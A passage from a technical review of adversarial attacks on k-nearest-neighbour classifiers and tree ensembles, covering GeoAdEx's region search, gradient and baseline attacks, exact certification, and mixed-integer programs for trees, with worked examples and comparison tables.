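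On a line, each cell has at most two neighbours, so a search that misses a facet cannot reach the cells beyond it. In higher dimensions, a cell usually has many more neighbours, and a search that misses one facet of an adversarial cell may still enter through another. It then returns the closest point on that facet, which may be only slightly farther away.

Training points left off the lists also tend to matter less, because their bisectors are usually farther out, where the bisectors of nearer points have often already closed off the cell. This holds less reliably when the training data form tight clusters. The 20 nearest points may then all belong to the same cluster, and the search is most likely to miss the facets that lead out of it. If each cluster has a single label, those are also the facets that lead to another label.

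### Missing constraints

If the search leaves a training point off the lists, it also omits that point's inequalities, so it works with a cell that is larger than the real one. A facet can then look closer than it is, or a bisector can seem to contain a facet where the real cell has none.

The simplest example is a 1-NN classifier in the plane, although GeoAdEx shortens the list only for larger k. The training points are (0, 0) and (2, 2), both labelled A, and (2, 0), labelled B. The input is (0, 1.5), which lies in the cell of (0, 0). With m = 1, the list for (0, 0) contains only (2, 0). The bisector between (0, 0) and (2, 0) is the vertical line x = 1, and its closest point to the input is (1, 1.5), at distance 1.

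But (1, 1.5) is closer to (2, 2) than to the other two training points, so the classifier labels it A. The attack would have reported a distance of 1 for a point that is not adversarial. Adding the missing constraint from (2, 2), which requires the coordinates to sum to at most 2, moves the solution to (1, 1), which is on the real facet. Its distance, √1.25 ≈ 1.12, is the robustness radius.

Sitawarin and colleagues make this correction for every adversarial facet by recomputing its distance with all the constraints. If the facet does not exist, the optimization problem has no solution and the search discards the facet. The correction can be slow, since with 3-NN and 10,000 training points it restores as many as 29,991 constraints. The search does not correct facets between cells with the same label, so it may enter some cells too early and spend time on sets of k points that have no cell.

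These remaining errors alone would not invalidate the result. Removing a constraint can never move a facet's closest point farther away, so the uncorrected distances are never too large. If the queue contained every facet, at least one would still have a recorded distance no greater than that to the closest adversarial point. The first adversarial facet to leave the queue with its distance measured correctly would then still be a closest one. The ReLU search of Fromherz and colleagues uses the same kind of underestimate when it measures distances to whole hyperplanes.

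The same reasoning makes it safe to discard distant facets. If a facet is too far away even when measured with too few constraints, its true distance is also too large. The approximate version therefore loses its guarantee by omitting facets, while the missing constraints mainly make it slower.

### Which guarantees remain

For k = 1, GeoAdEx tests all the bisectors, so only the time limit can keep it from finding the radius. If it runs out of time, it still has a valid lower bound. For larger k, it tests only those on the short list, so a search can finish well within the limit and still return the wrong distance.

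| Search | Returned distance is an upper bound | Last facet removed gives a lower bound | Returned distance is proved to be the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bisectors, finished | yes | yes | yes |
| All bisectors, out of time | yes | yes | no |
| Short list, finished | yes | no | no |
| Short list, out of time | yes | no | no |

The table applies when the solver correctly determines whether each facet exists. The upper bound also requires the search to have found at least one adversarial point, which the starting attack usually provides.

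A finished search therefore establishes the radius for k = 1, but for k = 3 it finds only the closest adversarial facet among those it tested, and the output doesn't show whether it missed a closer one. Running the search again with a larger m may find a closer point, but getting the same result doesn't prove that none exists. Proving that would require the lists to include every training point that can enter a visited cell.

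A time limit in seconds also makes the result depend on the computer. A faster machine visits more cells in 100 seconds and may return a smaller distance for the same classifier and input. Comparisons between classifiers are therefore more reliable when few searches reach the limit.

*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) later provided an exact guarantee for larger k by another method. This method is sound, meaning that it certifies an input only if no allowed change can alter its label, and complete, meaning that it certifies every such input. It divides the space into hypercubes and analyses a graph of which training points are nearer than others. It certified considerably more inputs than earlier methods, which were sound but incomplete. The method determines whether any change in a given set can alter the label, whereas GeoAdEx looks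 for the smallest change that does.

### Choosing the length of the list

A larger m increases the work in each cell. Raising m from 20 to 120 increases the maximum number of bisectors for 3-NN from 180 to 1,080, and the program for each bisector can have six times as many constraints. If a program's running time is proportional to the number of constraints, the work per cell can increase 36-fold before the search discards any distant facets.

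But a larger m can also shorten the search as a whole. With more of the real constraints included, the search underestimates the distance to fewer facets and queues fewer false ones, so it enters fewer cells unnecessarily. It is also less likely to miss the nearest adversarial facet. Finding that facet early lowers the upper bound, so the search can discard more of the remaining facets.

A longer list can decrease or increase the adversarial distance that the search returns. The search may find a closer adversarial facet, but it may also slow down so much that it reaches the time limit before getting to a facet that a shorter list would have led to.

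Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect on running time by counting how many of 100 inputs timed out at each setting. The paper does not state the value of k or the time limit for this experiment.

| m | Timeouts on Diabetes | Timeouts on Covtype |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 24 |
| 10 | 21 | 9 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 |
| 40 | 16 | 3 |
| 60 | 10 | 3 |
| 80 | 15 | 4 |
| 100 | 16 | 4 |
| 120 | 17 | 5 |

The shortest list had the most timeouts on both datasets, even though it required the least work per cell. Most of the drop in timeouts came by m = 20. After that, the counts changed little, rising slightly on Covtype and showing no clear trend on Diabetes. Diabetes had the fewest timeouts at m = 60, but that was only four fewer than at m = 20, too small a difference to say much about the best setting.

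The default of 20 therefore looks reasonable for these two datasets, but it may not be enough to find the closest adversarial point. The timeout count only measures whether searches finish, so a search that misses a facet and stops early at a more distant one counts as a success. To check the distances, an attacker could try several values of m on a sample of inputs and keep the smallest distance for each input, since every distance found is a valid upper bound regardless of m.

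### What the starting attack contributes

GeoAdEx begins with an adversarial point from the gradient-based attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*. If the exact search finishes, this point affects only its running time. The approximate search, however, returns this point as its answer if it misses every route to a closer adversarial cell or runs out of time before finding one.

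In the line example with the formula and m = 2, the search ends in its first cell, so it returns the starting attack's distance unchanged. A starting distance of 3.7 would remain 3.7, although the radius is 2.5. If the starting attack had already found the border at 3, the distance would be correct, but the search would not have helped to find or prove it.

When Sitawarin and colleagues removed the starting attack for k = 3, the total time on Covtype rose from 561 to 1,163 seconds. On Fourclass, 39 more inputs reached the time limit, and those inputs alone took 3,900 seconds.

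Part of the saving probably comes from bisectors that carry no facet. The solver can reject such a bisector as soon as the growing dual value rules out anything closer than the starting point. Without a starting point, the search has no distance to compare against until it finds its first adversarial facet, so the solver must continue until its other checks reject the bisector.

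## How do exact, approximate and baseline attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers compare?

GeoAdEx gets its starting point from a baseline attack, one of several simpler methods that do not search regions. Researchers compare these baselines with region searches to see whether searching regions is worth the extra work. For 1-NN it clearly is, because an exact attack finds closer adversarial points than every baseline and takes about as long as most of them. For larger k, the comparisons include no exact attack, and the best baseline does nearly as well as the best region search on many datasets.

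### Moving in a straight line

The simplest baselines choose a target and move the input straight towards it until the label changes. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) describes two of them. The mean attack moves the input towards the average of another class's training points, choosing the class whose average is nearest. With k = 1, the naive attack tries every training point from other classes as a target and keeps the shortest move that changes the label. For larger k, it starts a group with the nearest other-class point, then repeatedly adds the point from that point's class that is nearest to the group's average. When the group is large enough to win a majority vote among the k neighbours, the attack moves the input towards the group's average.

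In the plane example, the input is (0, 0), the own-class point is (0, 1), and the other-class points are (1.5, 1) and (0, −2). The mean attack moves the input toward the average of the other class, (0.75, −0.5), and the label changes only when the input reaches it, at a distance of 0.90. Moving the input toward (1.5, 1) also gives 0.90, because the path crosses the bisector between (0, 1) and (1.5, 1) at (0.75, 0.5). Moving it toward (0, −2) gives exactly 0.5, which is the robustness radius.

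Wang and colleagues showed that the naive attack is not always optimal for k = 1, contrary to Sitawarin and Wagner's claim, and that its error can be arbitrarily large. It is optimal in the plane example only because the input lies on the line through (0, 1) and (0, −2), so the move meets their bisector at a right angle. Suppose instead that the input is at (0, 0) and the only training points are (0, 10) in its class and (1.5, 10) in the other. The bisector is the vertical line at 0.75, so the radius is 0.75. The straight line from the input towards (1.5, 10) meets the bisector at (0.75, 5), which is 5.06 away.

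### Following the labels, or a smooth copy

Cheng and colleagues published a black-box attack in 2019 that needs only the classifier's labels. It uses binary search to measure how far the input must move in a given direction before its label changes. It then tries small changes of direction, estimates which change would shorten that distance, and repeats. Researchers can apply it unmodified to any classifier, including nearest neighbours and trees.

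An attack that improves by small turns can get stuck. In the plane example, the direction of (1.5, 1) gives a distance of 0.90, and turning towards the horizontal reduces it to 0.75. Turning further down increases the distance to 0.90 again at the corner where the two adversarial cells meet, after which it falls to 0.5. An attack that starts at the first direction and accepts only improvements would therefore stop at 0.75. A region search avoids this by measuring the distance to each cell separately.

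In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow proposed another approach, which replaces the nearest-neighbour classifier with a smooth substitute and follows the substitute's gradient. The classifier itself has no useful gradient, because its output is constant except where it jumps from one class to another. In the substitute, nearby training points count for more than distant ones. The attack succeeds only if the resulting point also fools the real classifier. How close that point is to the best adversarial point depends on how well the substitute's decision boundary matches the real one.

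### The gradient attack on a softened k-NN

The attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, called the gradient attack below, also smooths the classifier, but it concentrates on the few training points that could decide the vote. It selects m guide points, half from one other class and half from the input's own class, all near the input. It then looks for a point z that makes the following sum small:

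Σ max(0, w_i(‖g_i − z‖² − η²) + Δ) + c‖z − x‖².

Here g_i is a guide point, and η is the distance from z to its kth nearest training point, so only training points within η vote. The weight w_i is 1 for guide points of the other class, which should end up within η of z, and −1 for those of the input's own class, which should end up farther away. Only guide points on the wrong side of this distance add a penalty. The small constant Δ avoids ties. The last term keeps the change to the input small, and the attack tunes c by binary search.

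In the line example, the classifier is 3-NN, the input starts at 0.5, and four guide points are enough, with 2 and 5 from class B and 0 and 1 from class A. The third nearest training point is 1.5 away, so η² = 2.25. The point 5 is 4.5 away and adds a penalty of 20.25 − 2.25 = 18. The points 0 and 1 are each 0.5 away and add 2 each, while the point 2 is exactly at the limit and adds nothing. The pull towards 5 dominates, so the input moves right. Just past 3, the point 5 replaces 1 among the three nearest and the label becomes B.

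As z moves, its neighbours change, so the attack updates η and the guide points every few steps. By the time z reaches 3, the A point at 4.5 is closer than the A point at 0 and replaces it as a guide. The sum then penalises z for being near 4.5, even though a B majority can include one A point, so the attack can overshoot. To limit this, the attack regularly checks the real classifier's label and records the closest adversarial point found so far. It also repeats the descent from several starting positions, including nearby training points of other classes.

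The 2019 version of the attack by Sitawarin and Wagner fixed η and the guide points at the start and used a different smoothing function. The newer version, which updates η and the guide points during the attack, reduced the average distance on images of the digits 3 and 5 by 20% for k = 1, 24% for k = 3 and 22% for k = 5.

### What the studies measured

Four studies compare these attacks, but they use different norms and data, so their distances cannot be compared directly. Wang and colleagues (2019) measured l2 distances on full-size images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They attacked 100 correctly classified images and tuned every baseline until it always succeeded. Yang and colleagues (2020) measured l-infinity distances on nine two-class datasets, also for 100 correctly classified inputs. They scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1 and compressed the images to 25 features.

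The 2020 study of the gradient attack used the l2 norm and full-size images of the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each. Its 200 test images included any that the classifier misclassified. Sitawarin and colleagues (2021) also used the l2 norm. They attacked 100 test inputs from each of seven datasets and repeated this over ten random splits of the data.

An l2 distance of 1.5 across 784 pixels can't be compared directly with an l-infinity distance of 0.07 across 25 compressed features. Within one study, though, the ratio between two attacks' distances shows how much farther one attack moved the input than the other.

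### One nearest neighbour

Wang and colleagues give average distances and total times for 100 images:

| Attack on 1-NN | MNIST, l2 distance | MNIST, time | Fashion-MNIST, l2 distance | Fashion-MNIST, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.491 | 178 s | 1.128 | 131 s |
| QP-10 | 1.491 | 108 s | 1.128 | 66 s |
| QP-1 | 1.530 | 44 s | 1.142 | 38 s |
| Smooth substitute | 1.616 | 164 s | 1.264 | 146 s |
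| Straight line, best of 10 targets | 1.755 | 512 s | 1.413 | 504 s |
| Straight line, one target | 1.851 | 145 s | 1.446 | 116 s |
| Class mean | 4.561 | 41 s | 4.179 | 39 s |

The smooth substitute is the best baseline. The adversarial points it finds are 8% farther away than necessary on MNIST and 12% on Fashion-MNIST, and it saves little or no time. Trying ten straight lines takes almost three times as long as the exact attack on MNIST and gives a distance 18% too large. Only the class-mean attack is much faster than the exact one, but its distances are three to four times too large.

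The approximate attacks do far better. QP-1 takes about as long as the class-mean attack, and its average distance is only 2.6% above the exact one on MNIST and 1.2% on Fashion-MNIST. QP-10 matches the exact averages and saves 39% of the time on MNIST and half on Fashion-MNIST. Even so, the exact attack needs less than two seconds per image, so on data of this size there is little reason to accept an approximation. (The 8.3 seconds per image mentioned earlier for the same attack come from a run that processed the images one at a time. The runs in the table apparently handled several at once.)

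Yang and colleagues compared the exact and approximate attacks with three baselines: the black-box attack, the smooth substitute, and a straight-line attack towards the average of the k nearest other-class points. The table gives the best baseline in each case. This is the straight-line attack on every dataset except Australian, where it is the black-box attack.

| Dataset | 1-NN exact | 1-NN approximate | 1-NN best baseline | 3-NN approximate | 3-NN best baseline |
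|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.336 | 0.278 | 0.391 |
| Cancer | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.329 |
| Covtype | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.200 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.130 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 and 5 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.187 | 0.094 | 0.234 |
| Fourclass | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
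| Halfmoon | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.096 | 0.105 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.097 | 0.221 |

For 1-NN, the approximate attack matches the exact one to three decimal places on five datasets and is at most about 4% worse on the other four. The best baseline is 21% to 176% worse than the exact attack.

With k = 1, the straight-line attack moves towards the nearest point of another class, much like the single-target attack in the previous table. That attack was 24% worse than the exact attack on MNIST, whereas the straight-line attack is 130% worse on the digits 1 and 7. The norm probably explains part of the difference. The l-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any feature, so the smallest perturbation that reaches a bisector changes every relevant feature by the same amount. A straight line towards a training point changes some features a lot and others hardly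 at all, which is less of a disadvantage in the l2 norm.

These two studies were designed before the gradient attack existed, but the attack's own 2020 study tests 1-NN. The exact attack of Yang and colleagues took about 30 hours, and their approximate attack, with 50 regions, took about 2 hours. Both gave an average distance of 2.4753. The gradient attack took about 5 minutes and gave an average distance of 2.7475, 11% farther.

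Those 30 hours say more about one implementation than about exact search. In 2021, Sitawarin and colleagues timed three exact attacks on 1-NN:

| Dataset | Training points | Features | Yang and colleagues' attack | Wang and colleagues' attack | GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 490 | 14 | 72 s | 2 s | 17 s |
| Diabetes | 568 | 8 | 66 s | 2 s | 15 s |
| Fourclass | 662 | 2 | 59 s | 25 s | 39 s |
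| Covtype | 2,000 | 54 | 7,186 s | 10 s | 38 s |
| Gaussian | 10,000 | 20 | 9,109 s | 159 s | 476 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 12,000 | 25 | 18,461 s | 333 s | 19,307 s |
| Letters | 15,000 | 16 | 34,997 s | 78 s | 7,450 s |

All three attacks guarantee the same distance, so they differ only in running time. The sorted and screened attack of Wang and colleagues is the fastest on every dataset, and on Covtype it is more than 700 times as fast as the plain attack. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the plain attack's slowness to its general-purpose commercial solver, while the other two use greedy coordinate ascent. Screening must also contribute to the difference, because the plain attack has none.

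The outward search has no such advantage for k = 1. It must enter every cell closer than the radius and test bisectors in each one, while the sorted attack can go straight to the other class. This makes GeoAdEx about 95 times slower than the sorted attack on Letters. On Fashion-MNIST it is even slower than the plain attack, contrary to the paper's general statement that GeoAdEx is faster.

### Three or more neighbours

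None of the four studies includes an exact attack for k above 1, so their results can be used to rank the attacks but not to measure how far any of them is from the robustness radius.

For 3-NN in the l-infinity norm, the attack of Yang and colleagues finds smaller distances than all three of their baselines on all nine datasets. Its distances are 5% smaller than the best baseline's on Fourclass and 60% smaller on Fashion-MNIST classes 0 and 6. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues tested QP-greedy in the l2 norm on the digits 0 and 8. For k from 3 to 9, its distances were 9% to 17% smaller than those of an attack that moves in a straight line towards a group of points from the other class.

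These baselines were weak. On the digits 3 and 5, the gradient attack gave an average distance of 2.967 for 3-NN, against 2.986 for the attack of Yang and colleagues, and took 5 minutes instead of 11 hours. For 5-NN, the distances were 3.091 and 3.247, and the times were 5 minutes and 44 hours. Part of the difference in time comes from the hardware, because the gradient attack ran on a graphics processor, which suits it well. The quadratic programs are also at their slowest here, with 784 features and thousands of constraints each.

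Sitawarin and colleagues then compared both region-based attacks and the gradient attack with GeoAdEx. These are the average l2 distances for 3-NN:

| Dataset | Nearby-cell attack (Yang) | QP-greedy (Wang) | Gradient attack | GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.4658 | 0.4466 | 0.4242 | 0.3646 |
| Covtype | 0.2385 | 0.2134 | 0.1931 | 0.1448 |
| Diabetes | 0.1392 | 0.1164 | 0.1055 | 0.0786 |
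| Fourclass | 0.1209 | 0.1117 | 0.1079 | 0.1073 |
| Gaussian | 0.1138 | 0.0825 | 0.0442 | 0.0426 |
| Letters | 0.1370 | 0.1218 | 0.1128 | 0.1091 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 0.1773 | 0.1643 | 0.1554 | 0.1509 |

The four attacks rank in the same order in every row. The order is also constant for k = 5, and for k = 7 only the first two places change. The gradient attack, which searches no regions, always beats the two attacks that search only some of them.

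The average radius can be no larger than GeoAdEx's average distance, so the table shows that the nearby-cell attack overshoots the radius by at least 77% on Diabetes and 167% on Gaussian. For 1-NN, the same heuristic was off by at most about 4% on the nine datasets of Yang and colleagues. The norms differ, but a gap this wide fits the explanation that for larger k many adversarial cells contain no training point.

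GeoAdEx's lead over the gradient attack is smaller. On average across the seven datasets, its distances are 11% shorter for k = 3, 8% shorter for k = 5 and 4% shorter for k = 7. Much of the lead comes from a few datasets. For k = 3, the two attacks' 95% confidence intervals overlap on all datasets except Australian, Covtype and Diabetes. For k = 7, they overlap on all seven.

For k = 7, GeoAdEx also has slightly larger averages than the gradient attack on Australian, Letters and Fashion-MNIST. This is odd because GeoAdEx starts from a point found by the gradient attack and never returns anything worse. The differences are at most about 2%, so they could be noise if the two attacks were run on different random inputs. GeoAdEx may also have started from the result of a shorter version of the gradient attack. In either case, the outward search contributed very little on these datasets within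 its limit of 100 seconds per input.

No comparison tests the gradient attack or GeoAdEx in the l-infinity norm. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* covers only l2 because gradient methods generally do poorly at minimising the l-infinity norm. The nearby-cell attack may therefore rank higher in l-infinity, where it needs only a linear program for each cell.

### Distance against time

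The distances above come from attacks run with default settings, and GeoAdEx usually ran much longer than the others. To compare them more fairly, Sitawarin and colleagues ran each attack many times on Australian, Covtype and Diabetes, using settings that gave it progressively more time, and plotted average distance against total time. For GeoAdEx, they varied the length of the neighbour list and the time limit. For the gradient attack, they increased the number of optimisation steps and how often it checked progress.

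With about one second per input, GeoAdEx is a poor choice on Australian and Diabetes, where at least one other attack is faster and finds closer adversarial examples. With more time, GeoAdEx finds closer examples than any other attack given the same running time. Its distances are then 10% smaller than the next best on Australian, 15% smaller on Covtype and 20% smaller on Diabetes.

Like the nearby-cell attack and QP-greedy, the gradient attack hardly benefits from extra time. It tends to end at the same nearby border however many steps it takes, just as small turns in the plane example lead back to 0.75. GeoAdEx can use extra time to search new cells, and the distances it found kept falling as the time limit rose. Because GeoAdEx also starts with the gradient attack, the curves in effect compare that attack alone with the same attack followed by an outward search. Adding the search therefore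 never increases the distance found.

### Problems in the recorded running times

The 2021 paper's table of running times for the default settings contains several errors or contradictions. It lists identical times and confidence intervals for k = 3, 5 and 7. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, because the work per cell grows with k, so the table cannot be used to determine how running time depends on k.

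The gradient attack is never the fastest in the table, although the text says it always is. On the Australian dataset it takes 654 seconds, while the nearby-cell attack takes 8. On Letters it takes 3,372 seconds, while QP-greedy takes 259. This is also the reverse of the 2020 result, in which the gradient attack took minutes and the nearby-cell attack took hours.

Different conditions could explain much of the reversal. In 2021 all attacks ran on CPUs, whereas the gradient attack had previously used a GPU. The nearby-cell attack had compiled code that used several cores, while the others were plain Python. The Australian dataset also has only 14 features and 490 training points, which makes each quadratic program small. These conditions do not resolve the disagreement between the sentence in the text and the table.

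GeoAdEx takes 727 seconds on Covtype, and according to the paper this includes the gradient attack that starts it. But the full gradient attack alone takes 1,225 seconds. A shorter starting attack would explain both this discrepancy and how GeoAdEx could do worse than the full gradient attack for k = 7. The paper says the length of the starting attack is adjustable, but it does not give the setting used for these figures.

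The account of the distances also contains a smaller error. According to the text, GeoAdEx does notably well on Gaussian and Covtype, with distances up to 25% smaller than those of the second-best attack. In the table of distances, the 25% reductions are on Covtype and Diabetes, and the largest reduction on Gaussian is 13%, for k = 5. The running-time errors do not affect these distances, but they make it hard to tell how much running time each improvement took. The curves of distance against time are better evidence of this, because they come from separate runs on another machine.

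### The effect of class overlap

GeoAdEx's lead varies from almost nothing to a quarter of the distance. Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that the size of the lead depends on how much the classes overlap. When the classes are well separated, the nearest adversarial region is usually large and contains many training points, so simple attacks find it. If the classes are mixed, small cells with alternating labels surround the input, and an attack that does not check all the nearby cells can easily miss the closest adversarial one.

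They measured overlap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For points from one class, this is the average logarithm of the ratio between each point's likelihood under its own class's distribution and its likelihood under the other's. It is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For each class they took the divergence to the closest other class, then averaged over the classes. They call the result "class closeness", although a smaller value means closer classes.

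To control the overlap directly, the experiment used two synthetic classes with 20 features each. Both were round Gaussian clouds with variance 1, centred at α and −α along the first feature. The divergence between them is 2α², so varying α from 0.3 to 1.5 raised it from 0.18 to 4.5. Even the best possible classifier would mislabel about 38% of inputs at α = 0.3 and about 7% at α = 1.5.

With 5-NN, GeoAdEx's lead over all the other attacks was largest when the clouds overlapped most. The paper describes GeoAdEx as up to five times better than the baselines. That fits the results for the nearby-cell attack, whose average distance on the standard Gaussian dataset (α = 0.5) was 4.4 times GeoAdEx's for k = 5 and 5.2 times for k = 7. The gradient attack performed much better under overlap, with distances on the same dataset only 15% (k = 5) and 9% (k = 7) larger than GeoAdEx's.

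On the real datasets the true distributions are unknown, so the study estimated the divergence from samples. For 3-NN, GeoAdEx's lead over the two other region-based attacks was again clearest where the classes were close, for instance on Diabetes. The accuracy of 3-NN gives a rough idea of the same thing, since mixed classes are hard to tell apart. The last three columns show how much smaller GeoAdEx's average distance is than the gradient attack's, with a minus sign where it is larger:

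| Dataset | Accuracy of 3-NN | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 66.0% | 3.6% | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Covtype | 71.5% | 25.0% | 18.6% | 14.8% |
| Diabetes | 75.5% | 25.5% | 16.0% | 4.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 79.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% | −1.8% |
| Australian | 80.5% | 14.0% | 2.9% | −0.5% |
| Letters | 94.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | −2.1% |
| Fourclass | 99.5% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The attacks show almost no difference on the two datasets that 3-NN classifies well, and all the large differences are on datasets it classifies badly. Class overlap doesn't fully explain the differences, because 3-NN is about equally accurate on Fashion-MNIST and Australian, yet the lead for k = 3 is 3% on Fashion-MNIST and 14% on Australian. Fashion-MNIST has 12,000 training points and Australian has 490, so an outward search has many more cells to cover on Fashion-MNIST within its time limit.

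The extra search has limited practical value because it helps most where the classifier is wrong about a quarter of the time or more without an attack, and few people would rely on such a classifier where security matters. It is more useful to researchers comparing the robustness of several classifiers on difficult data, where a weak attack could make one look much safer than it is.

### Later work

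The 2021 study appears to be the most recent to compare these attacks directly. Later research on the robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers has measured other things.

*Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming* (2023) searches for the exact closest point with a desired label for k from 5 to 35, with up to 4,000 training points and an hour for each problem. Its classifier finds neighbours by l1 distance, so the bisectors have bends and the regions need not be convex. It compares solvers and ways of shrinking the problem, but does not compare its method with earlier attacks. One of the ways of shrinking the problem resembles screening. Suppose the search already has a suitable point at distance d from the input, and that point's k nearest training points lie within ε of it. Any training point more than 3d +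 ε from the input can then be left out, because it cannot be among the k nearest at any closer solution.

Barceló and colleagues (2025) tested only k = 1. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) compares classifiers rather than attacks. On 135 two-class image problems, 1-NN had a higher average accuracy under attack than networks trained with TRADES, a method for making networks robust.

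Other researchers have worked on certifying inputs. In *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation*, Ranzato (2024) replaces each feature's value with a range and runs an approximate version of k-NN on the ranges. If only one label is possible, the input is safe. Ranzato and colleagues made this kind of certification exact in 2025. Both works report how many inputs they can certify, whereas the attack studies report how far away the adversarial points are. An exact certifier could in principle fill the main gap in the comparisons for k above 1. Running it at different distances for the same input would narrow down the robustness radius and show how far the distances found by GeoAdEx and the gradient attack are from it.

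## How are the searches restricted for tree ensembles, and what does that cost?

For a single decision tree, exact search is quick and finds much closer adversarial points than the alternatives. In 2020, Yang and colleagues compared it with a black-box attack and an older heuristic for trees, using the l-infinity norm and trees at most five levels deep. On random forests they compared only the black-box attack and their approximate attack, which searches the regions around nearby training points. These are the average distances:

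| Dataset | One tree, exact | One tree, best alternative | Forest, approximate | Forest, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.070 | 0.139 | 0.446 | 0.364 |
| Cancer | 0.255 | 0.334 | 0.383 | 0.451 |
| Covtype | 0.051 | 0.083 | 0.214 | 0.233 |
| Diabetes | 0.085 | 0.133 | 0.184 | 0.181 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 0.079 | 0.134 | 0.188 | 0.206 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 and 5 | 0.115 | 0.185 | 0.246 | 0.188 |
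| Fourclass | 0.137 | 0.197 | 0.133 | 0.159 |
| Halfmoon | 0.085 | 0.098 | 0.149 | 0.182 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 0.123 | 0.171 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On single trees, the best alternative attack overshoots the robustness radius by 15% to 99%. On forests, the approximate attack finds closer adversarial examples than the black-box attack on five of the nine datasets. The paper lists the black-box attack as better on the other four, although the two tie on MNIST. Without exact distances for the forests, these results don't show how much either attack overshoots the radius.

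### Counting leaf tuples

An ensemble of 100 trees with 8 leaves each has 8^100 leaf tuples, or about 2 × 10^90. Finding the closest point in any one tuple's box is easy, so the difficulty is choosing which boxes to examine.

Most tuples are empty, which is easiest to see with few features. A tree with 8 leaves has 7 thresholds, so the ensemble of 100 trees has 700. If two features have 350 thresholds each, the thresholds cut the plane into 351² = 123,201 rectangles. All inputs in a rectangle reach the same leaves, so at most 123,201 tuples are non-empty. With ten features this limit rises to about 3 × 10^18, and with hundreds of features it is too high to be useful.

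The following ensemble is small enough to search by hand:

| Tree | Test | Value if true | Value if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first feature below 3 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | second feature below 2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | first feature below 5 | 0 | +1 |

The label is B if the total is positive and A if it is negative. The input (0, 0) has a total of −2, so its label is A. Two of the eight leaf tuples are empty, because no number is both below 3 and at least 5. Of the other six, only the input's own tuple has the label A. The closest of the five adversarial boxes begins at (0, 2), so the robustness radius is 2. The next closest begins at (3, 0), at distance 3.

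### The exact program

Kantchelian and colleagues avoid listing the tuples by describing the whole ensemble in one mixed-integer program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. The program has a variable p for each distinct test, equal to 1 if the changed input passes and 0 if it fails, and a variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise.

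The constraints make these variables describe a real input with the other label:

- The tests on each feature must agree. A number below 3 is also below 5, so if the thresholds on a feature are in increasing order, then p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.
- The leaf variables in each tree add up to 1. At the root, p equals the sum of the leaf variables on the "true" side. At any lower node, the sum on the "true" side is at most p, and the sum on the "false" side is at most 1 − p.
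- The leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf variable, add up to a total on the other side of zero.

Once the test variables are fixed, these constraints force exactly one leaf variable per tree to equal 1. The program can therefore declare the leaf variables as continuous between 0 and 1, which leaves the solver fewer integer variables.

The test variables also determine the distance, because they fix the interval that each feature lies in, and the smallest change that brings the feature into that interval is a known number. The l1 distance and the squared l2 distance are therefore each a constant plus a weighted sum of the test variables. For the l-infinity norm, the program adds a variable b that must be at least as large as the change to every feature, and minimises b.

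In the three-tree example, each tree has only one test, so the leaf variables drop out. The program for the squared l2 distance is

minimise 29 − 9p₁ − 4p₂ − 16p₃ subject to 5 − 3p₁ − 3p₂ − p₃ ≥ 0 and p₁ ≤ p₃.

A standard solver first allows fractional values, which gives a minimum of 8/3 at p₁ = 1, p₂ = 1/3 and p₃ = 1, so the radius is at least √(8/3) ≈ 1.63. Since p₂ must be a whole number, the solver then tries both values. With p₂ = 0 the minimum is 4, at the point (0, 2). With p₂ = 1 the minimum is 6 even when the other variables may be fractions, so the solver discards that half of the search. The radius is therefore √4 = 2. This method is called branch and bound. Like the screening of nearest-neighbour cells, it can rule out many leaf tuples together with one easily computed bound.

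The program can also include rules about which inputs are possible. For example, if several yes-or-no features represent the categories of one variable, one more equation ensures that exactly one of them is "yes".

The exact program's size grows only in proportion to the ensemble, but the solving time can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues trained one boosted model of 1,000 trees on adversarial points to make it harder to attack, and the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. They then gave the solver a starting point from a faster attack, which repeatedly changes the single feature that shifts the total most until the label flips. They used the best point the solver found in an hour, so for this model the exact program gave only upper bounds on the radius.

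### Changing one tree at a time

The leaf-tuple attack of Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, examines far fewer tuples by making small changes to one that already has another label:

1. Pick a random point with another label and use binary search to move it towards the input until it is just past the border. Find its leaf tuple.
2. List the non-empty tuples that differ from this one in exactly one tree.
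3. Among those with another label, take the one whose box is closest to the input. If it is closer than the current box, move there and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

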